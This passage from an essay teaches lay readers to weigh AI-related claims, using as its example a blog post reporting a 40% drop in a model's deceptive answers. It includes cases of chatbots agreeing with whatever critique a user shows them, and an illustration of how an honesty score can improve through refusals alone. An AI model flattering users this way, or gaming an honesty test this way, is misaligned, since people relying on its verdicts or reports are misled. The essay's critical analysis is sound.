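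METR got much more data for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but could publish less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

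The same project shows that an accurate public statement can omit what a reader most needs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean 1.3. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, described as more likely too high than too low, but with a figure above 2 still plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.

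The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Checking the blog post

The 40% figure could come from a repeatable experiment or from private evidence, depending on what the author has released. The lawyer can find out which in a few minutes and then decide how much more to check.

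| Time | Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Open the source cited for the deception test | Whether it exists and measures what the post says it does | Whether the new result is right, since the source is older |
| Ten minutes | Find the baseline and the sample size | Whether the drop could easily be chance | Whether the author counted correctly |
| Ten minutes | Look for released code and data | Whether others could rerun the experiment | Whether they would get 40% |
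| An afternoon | Read some of the model's answers | What the author counts as deceptive | Whether the author left answers out |
| Days, mostly waiting | Ask the author for a missing number | Whether the post left out something important | Whether the reply is true, unless there are data to compare it with |
| Days, mostly waiting | Ask a researcher who has used the test | Known flaws in the test | Mistakes in data that nobody else has seen |

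She should open the source that matters most to the claim and skip the background references. If the post uses someone else's deception test, that source is the paper that introduced the test. Its abstract might show that the test covers only lies about the model's own instructions, which would make "deceptive answers" far too broad a description.

For the baseline, she needs the number of deceptive answers before and after the training. A rough rule is to add the two numbers and take the square root of the sum. If the drop is less than twice that square root, it could easily be due to chance. A fall from 10 to 6 fails this test, because the drop is 4 and the square root of 16 is also 4. A fall from 1,000 to 600 passes, because the drop is 400 and the square root of 1,600 is only 40. A cut of exactly 40% passes if there were at least 40 deceptive answers to begin with.

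The rule assumes that both models answered the same number of questions and that the questions were reasonably different from one another. It accounts only for chance variation in the answers. Training the same model again might produce a different result, so a result from one training run can mislead even if it is based on thousands of questions.

She also needs to know how many questions the model answered. Suppose the original model answers all 1,000 test questions and 100 of its answers are deceptive. The trained model refuses 400 of the questions, and 60 of its 600 answers are deceptive. The author can truthfully report 40% fewer deceptive answers, but the whole drop comes from the refusals, since one answer in ten is deceptive both before and after training.

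If the author has released the model's answers, the lawyer can check a sample without knowing any machine learning, because the answers are in ordinary language. She can pick 30 at random from those the author counted as honest and read them with the questions. It would be better to mix in some that the author counted as deceptive and judge them all before looking at the author's decisions. If one in ten of the "honest" answers were really deceptive, a random 30 would have only a 4% chance of including none. She may be a poor judge of technical answers, and she can't tell from the file whether it contains every answer, but she will understand much better what the 40% refers to.

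A reader probably can't rerun the experiment in an afternoon, even if the code is available. Gundersen and colleagues set a 40-hour limit, which was often too short even for people who knew the field.

Writing to the author takes little effort, and it works better with a narrow question. A chatbot can hand the author a paragraph of reassurance in reply to "Are you confident in this result?" Someone who ran the experiment can look up the answer to a more specific question, such as "How many questions did the model refuse before and after training, and did you count refusals as honest?" A dishonest author could invent the numbers, but the data might later contradict them.

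There is some evidence that asking authors helps. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. Gundersen and colleagues report that the rate rose to 84% after Raff contacted the authors. Authors who reply may also have work in better order, so the replies may not explain the whole increase. Silence is harder to interpret, since a busy author may ignore a stranger's question about a good result.

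The lawyer could also ask a researcher who has used the deception test whether a model can score well on it without becoming more honest. The answer bears on the critic's objection that the method only teaches the model to pass the test. If the researcher says yes, the lawyer can ask whether anyone has tried the trained model on a different test. She would learn more from another team's result on questions the author never saw than from anything in the original post.

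If the author has released no data and doesn't reply, and no other team has tried the method, the reader can't see the evidence for the claim. Readers of Anthropic's public report couldn't see the evidence either, but an outside reviewer had seen it, which isn't true here.

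## Deciding whom to trust when the claim cannot be checked

When the lawyer can't see the evidence for the 40% figure, she has to decide whose word to take. Most of the signals on Goldman's list, such as credentials and track records, come from outside the text. These should have weakened less than good prose has, because an LLM can write a fluent post for anyone but can't give them a ten-year record of correct predictions. Agreement is the exception, because LLMs make it easy to repeat one source's claim in many texts that look independent.

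### Ten articles that agree

Suppose ten writers each publish an article saying that the training method works. Each would say so with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If all ten investigated independently, their combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but if nine of them copied the tenth, it is still 2.

The lawyer usually doesn't know which of these happened. Let c be the chance that all ten articles come from one source. The likelihood ratio for ten articles that agree is then

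[c × 0.8 + (1 − c) × 0.8¹⁰] ÷ [c × 0.4 + (1 − c) × 0.4¹⁰]

| Chance of a single source (c) | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is true, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 28 | 97% |
| 5% | 7.1 | 88% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 69% |
| 100% | 2 | 67% |

Even a 1% chance of copying cuts the ratio from 1,024 to 28. Ten independent writers would all endorse a false claim about once in 10,000 times, but ten copies would do so four times in ten. So if the claim is false and all ten articles endorse it, copying is almost certainly the reason, even if it had only a 1% chance beforehand. Two reports that she knows to be independent have a ratio of 4, which makes them stronger evidence than ten reports with an even chance of a common source.

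When several news sites repeat a claim, their common source is often a press release. Peter Woit, who writes the physics blog Not Even Wrong, discusses one in *HEP-TH and AI*. King's College London announced that string theory was "finally testable" thanks to AI, based on a paper in a respected journal. Ten news sites reprinting the announcement would have added no evidence for the claim. The comments under Woit's post were more useful. One commenter, using the name of one of the paper's authors, explained that the "AI" was a machine-learning technique for speeding up statistical inference. Another asked whether the method could test string theory itself or only the particular model the researchers had fitted to data.

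Writers who ask the same chatbot can also repeat the same mistake in different words. The lawyer can't see their chats, but she can check where each article got the 40% figure. If the articles all link to the blog post or quote only its author, she has only one source for the figure.

### A paper that passed peer review

Peer review is supposed to provide at least one independent reading by specialists. In late 2025 the peer-reviewed journal Physics Letters B published the physicist Stephen Hsu's *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, which examines whether certain changes to quantum mechanics would conflict with relativity. Hsu wrote in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the paper's main idea came from GPT-5. The paper's acknowledgements, however, say he used three AI models mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work.

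Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first thought the paper was correct but unnecessary, because the physicists Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. After a closer reading, he changed his mind and argued in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) that GPT-5's test detects the wrong property. The test picks out theories in which distant places affect each other directly, whether or not those theories contain the change to quantum mechanics that Hsu was asking about. It therefore passes a theory by Steven Weinberg that contains the change and, by Gisin and Polchinski's argument, conflicts with relativity.

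Another specialist, Diósi (2026), also rejects the paper. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* argues that the paper's central claim is wrong because the equation Hsu studied still has the form that relativity requires. Theories of this kind allow influences faster than light. Diósi says the equation keeps the required form despite these influences, while Oppenheim counts them as a violation of relativity. Both critics reject the paper, but they seem to disagree about the physics.

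The lawyer can use the verdict without understanding the disagreement. Diósi doesn't cite Oppenheim and argues on different grounds, so their rejections look more like two independent judgments than one repeating the other. The lawyer still can't tell which of them is right about relativity, but she doesn't need to unless she wants to rely on the answer.

Woit drew a much broader conclusion in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, writing that the field has no mechanism to recognise and suppress bad work. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied in the comments that "nonsense" was a harsh word for Hsu's paper, though she hadn't read it in detail. Woit's conclusion is too strong, because two physicists had published objections to the paper within about three months. But OpenAI executives had promoted it as evidence that AI can contribute original ideas to physics, which gave specialists an unusual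 reason to read it closely. Few of them will read an ordinary paper with the same kind of error as closely.

### The retreat to status

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may fall back on authors' pedigree when they can learn less from the text. Readers may already be doing something similar. In a comment on Woit's post *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), Kevin Zhou described meeting senior physicists who no longer read arXiv, and expected people to retreat to private channels and conversations at the coffee machine. An outsider's paper can reach readers in those settings only if an insider mentions it.

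An invented example shows why individual readers judge posts by the author's institution and what they miss by doing so. Of 1,000 posts, 200 come from authors at well-known institutions, and 120 of those are sound, a chance of 0.60. The other 800 come from unknown authors, and 200 of those are sound, a chance of 0.25. The lawyer's threshold for opening a post was 0.375, so she is right to skip the unknown authors, but she then misses 200 of the 320 sound posts.

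She can do better by starting with status and then checking whether an unknown author has an earlier result that somebody else has confirmed. Suppose that 60% of the sound posts by unknown authors, and 20% of the unsound ones, come from people who have one. That gives her 120 sound posts and 120 unsound ones, so each has a 0.50 chance of being sound. If she opens these too, she finds 240 of the 320 sound posts instead of 120. The 80 she still misses are by honest newcomers who have no confirmed earlier result.

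An endorser's status also has to be relevant to the claim. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Before publishing the proof, the company took it to David Gross, a Nobel laureate. Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned journalist, describes this in *Yang-Mills Exists* as a bid for approval from a pillar of the field. Gross made an important discovery about the theory but isn't known for this kind of mathematics. The four people he recruited included Arthur Jaffe, a major figure in making such theories mathematically rigorous, and Michael Douglas, who had followed this problem for twenty years. The committee accepted the proof in November. Jaffe's and Douglas's names were better evidence than Gross's Nobel Prize, which a lay reader would have noticed first.

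AI also lets experts publish on subjects further from their own expertise. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit discusses a 123-page paper by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, on a subject in which, as far as Woit knew, Craig had never published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied much of the rigorous mathematics. Craig tested the model's work and explained in detail what it had done, so there is no reason to think worse of the paper. But readers can no longer assume that an expert whose name is on a paper could have produced the argument alone.

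Two institutions that approve a paper may not have judged it independently. One commenter on *Looks Like it is Happening…* noted that arXiv reconsiders papers it has rejected if a reputable journal publishes them. A reader who sees such a paper in both places might count two approvals when arXiv has only deferred to the journal.

### Records and interests

A track record is useful to an outsider if the author made each prediction before the outcome was known, the prediction was precise enough to fail, and anyone can look up what happened. In a small example, Woit reported on a blog in February 2026 that submissions to arXiv's section for high-energy theory had nearly doubled, from 659 in January 2025 to 1,137 in January 2026. A reader pointed out that Woit had searched by the date of the latest revision. Searching by the original date gave 544 and 617, a rise of 13%. Woit put the correction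 at the top of the post and added that if the rise was real, it should be unmistakable by the end of the year. In August, submissions were 49% higher than a year before.

Anyone can repeat that search, so readers can check this part of Woit's record themselves. It contains a false alarm, a prompt correction and a prediction that has held up so far. It is much less useful for judging Woit's view that the extra papers are uninteresting, which no search can settle.

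Even a long record can mislead if the reader sees only the successes. If 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average one gets all ten right. Someone with 1,024 accounts can use an LLM to write confident forecasts for all of them in an afternoon, then delete the accounts whose forecasts turn out wrong. A record is therefore stronger evidence if someone other than the author keeps it, or if the author committed in advance to publishing the wrong forecasts too.

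Levy raises a different problem with the example of a car mechanic. If new brake pads work well, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the car needed them. Similarly, an AI company whose mathematical proofs have passed a computer check has earned trust in its proofs, but this is little help in judging its statement that a model is honest.

A claimant's interests are easier to find than their track record, but readers often infer too much from them. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) describes a post in which Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, said GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing answers on the internet, and Weil deleted the post. A reader who concluded that OpenAI's claims about mathematics were worthless would have been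 wrong a year later, when its models were solving open problems and many of the proofs came with Lean code. A strong interest is a reason to wait for someone else to check the claim, but it doesn't show what the check will find.

Statements against an author's interest deserve more weight. Woit describes Hsu as an AI entrepreneur with a motive to promote the idea that AI can do theoretical physics. Yet The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports Hsu's warning that AI is like a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss. This warning is more credible than his announcement of the paper because he gains less from it.

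Disclosure helps in a similar way. Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about a difficult physics calculation by its model Claude. Von Hippel disclosed the payment, compared it with normal rates for journalism, and admitted not having seen the model's logs. Readers can't tell how much the payment influenced the account, but they know which part relies on the company's word. Von Hippel also notes that the calculation was particularly easy to verify.

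### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers collect much of this evidence before they read a text closely. They scan an unfamiliar page, then open new tabs and look up what others say about its source, a habit known as *lateral reading*. In 2019 Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared 10 fact-checkers with 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time. Wineburg, McGrew and others later tested six lessons in high-school classes with 499 students, and those who had the lessons improved more than those taught as usual.

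Those studies were about websites written by people, and mostly about who was behind them. The method ought to suit AI-written text well, since it doesn't depend on the polish that an LLM adds. Someone who reads only Hsu's paper sees a journal's name, equations, references and a statement that the author has checked everything, but a search for the title now also turns up the origin of the main idea and two specialists' objections. A search on the day of publication would have found neither objection, because nobody had written one yet. Similarly, the lawyer learns very little when a search finds nothing about a new blog post by an unknown author.

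Journalists do some of the work of judging experts for their readers, but the science journalist Time (2025) writes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that reporters often lack the competence to assess what experts tell them. A reporter who needs a quick comment on a Sunday shift will probably call a familiar name. Quoting an expert gives authority to both the expert and the press, so an expert can be well known partly because of earlier coverage.

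Time also draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that reporters use quotations as a form of evidence. The quoted expert makes the claim and takes responsibility for it, so the reporter doesn't have to decide whether it is true. A reader who takes the article as confirmation has therefore learned only that the expert said it.

Von Hippel explains that a science journalist is supposed to find an independent expert, and that some editors won't publish a story about a result unless such an expert speaks well of it. This is a real filter, and readers can see whether a story has been through it. The lawyer should look for a named person who had no part in the work and who comments on the 40% figure itself, not just on the importance of AI honesty.

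Von Hippel gets many messages from people who believe they have made a breakthrough with AI. He treats the fact that they wrote to him as a bad sign, because someone who knew the field would have written to one of the few specialists who work on that exact question. This test is harsh on newcomers, but it is easier to pass than getting hired by a famous employer, because anyone can read the literature and find out who those specialists are.

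### Asking an AI assistant

An AI assistant can read the whole paper and answer the lawyer's questions in seconds. Its verdict is useful only if it would have been different had the paper been wrong. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, and none found the error until he pointed to it. GPT-5.1 then responded that he had "landed on the crux of the issue".

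That praise is no better evidence than the reviews that missed the error. In *We are in the era of Science Slop*, Oppenheim, who blogs as superposer (2025), gives a second example, a paper in Nature that he and others had criticised. He writes that an LLM will probably call the paper groundbreaking. If told that it contains at least two significant mistakes, the model fails to find them, but if shown the critique, it agrees that the paper is fatally flawed. If a model endorses any well-written objection, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence that the objection is correct. Diósi's comment therefore supports Oppenheim's verdict on Hsu's paper, but GPT-5.1's agreement does not.

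These informal trials tested models that are now a year old, on papers that a critic had chosen because they had fooled people. GPT-5.1 did better than the other models because it noticed that Hsu's paper made no new contribution. AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so current models may well catch such errors. Their tendency to agree with the user is a separate problem that greater ability may not fix.

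Several AI models may not give independent opinions. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri describes Hsu's method, in which one AI proposes an idea, another criticises it, and their eventual agreement suggests that the idea is good. If each of three models misses an error half the time, independently of the others, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If they were trained on the same texts and tend to miss the same errors, all three could miss it up to 50% of the time. Models from three companies missed the error in Hsu's paper. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to count each model as an independent check.

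A checker can also repeat an author's mistake by following the author's method. After Woit announced that physics submissions had nearly doubled, Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, asked an AI agent to verify the numbers. Within minutes it confirmed them, except for one that was off by two. Chang then noticed that the search page offered another kind of date. The agent had missed the error because it followed Chang's request, which contained it too.

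Whether an assistant guesses or replies "I don't know" when it lacks an answer matters as much as how often it is right. Suppose two assistants each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 24 wrong answers and replies "I don't know" 16 times, while the second gives 2 wrong answers and replies "I don't know" 38 times. Of the questions each one tries to answer, the first gets 71% right and the second 97%. A lay reader can't tell from an answer's tone whether it is a guess, so the second assistant is a much better checker, although a test that counted only correct answers would rank them equally.

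Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that people should trust an AI source only if it has demonstrated its competence and others can test what it says. The researchers work at Google, which sells such systems, but the standard is sensible. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised "reviewer agents" might flag inconsistent methods and verify claims for editors, but are unsure whether these would help or create new problems.

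For now, the lawyer gets more from an assistant by asking it to find things than by asking for its opinion. It can look for criticism of the deception test, people who have tried the method, and the original source of the number repeated in ten articles. She can then read the sources it finds herself. She should also avoid telling it what she suspects, since it may just agree.

### Whether lay readers should judge experts at all

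Levy's objection applies whichever signals a reader uses. Experts engage in *epistemic trespassing* when they judge questions in another field, where they are usually unreliable despite their training. A lay reader who picks a side in a dispute between experts is doing the same thing with less training, so Levy thinks we should trust the reader's judgement even less.

Levy argues that choosing the better expert still requires some knowledge of the science. For example, a reader who relies on a scientific consensus would have to know whether it is independent enough, and that depends on how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. A biologist properly accepts the theory of evolution without having tested it, and most research depends on colleagues' work that nobody on the team could repeat. People who deny climate change exploit the difficulty of judging independence by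 calling the consensus groupthink. They can also point to impressive credentials on their own side, such as those of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. She thinks ordinary citizens can find out with a simple web search whether someone has a degree in the subject, does research in it or leads the field. The higher someone ranks on this scale, the more weight she thinks citizens should give them. A reviewer of Levy's paper suggested that outsiders could also look at long-standing patterns of training and citation. Levy accepts that such patterns separate experts from cranks, but doubts that they separate experts from sophisticated imitators, who will blame gatekeeping for having few supporters.

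Levy is persuasive about disputes that have lasted for years. As he says, the easy cases have been settled by then, because if a track record could decide the matter, people would already have used it. But the criteria are still useful for new claims that nobody has had time to sort, such as the one in the blog post. A reader doesn't need to know machine learning to notice that ten articles share a source or that the author's employer sells the model.

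The lawyer can also rely on the claim less, without settling the dispute or ignoring it. In the physics case, she would be trespassing if she decided between Oppenheim and Diósi on what relativity requires, but not if she declined to build anything on Hsu's result while two specialists reject it. Levy would say that she is only extending her trust in the specialists' universities and institutes to a new case, and that is probably right. Her decision is still better than the one she would have made from the paper alone.

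Levy himself advises improving the institutions that readers already trust. He compares the task with trade in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when buyers could no longer know every seller personally and came to rely on food laws, trade associations and stock exchanges. Improving institutions is slow and can't help the lawyer this week. It also requires inspectors with access to what they are judging, as METR had when it read Anthropic's internal risk report.
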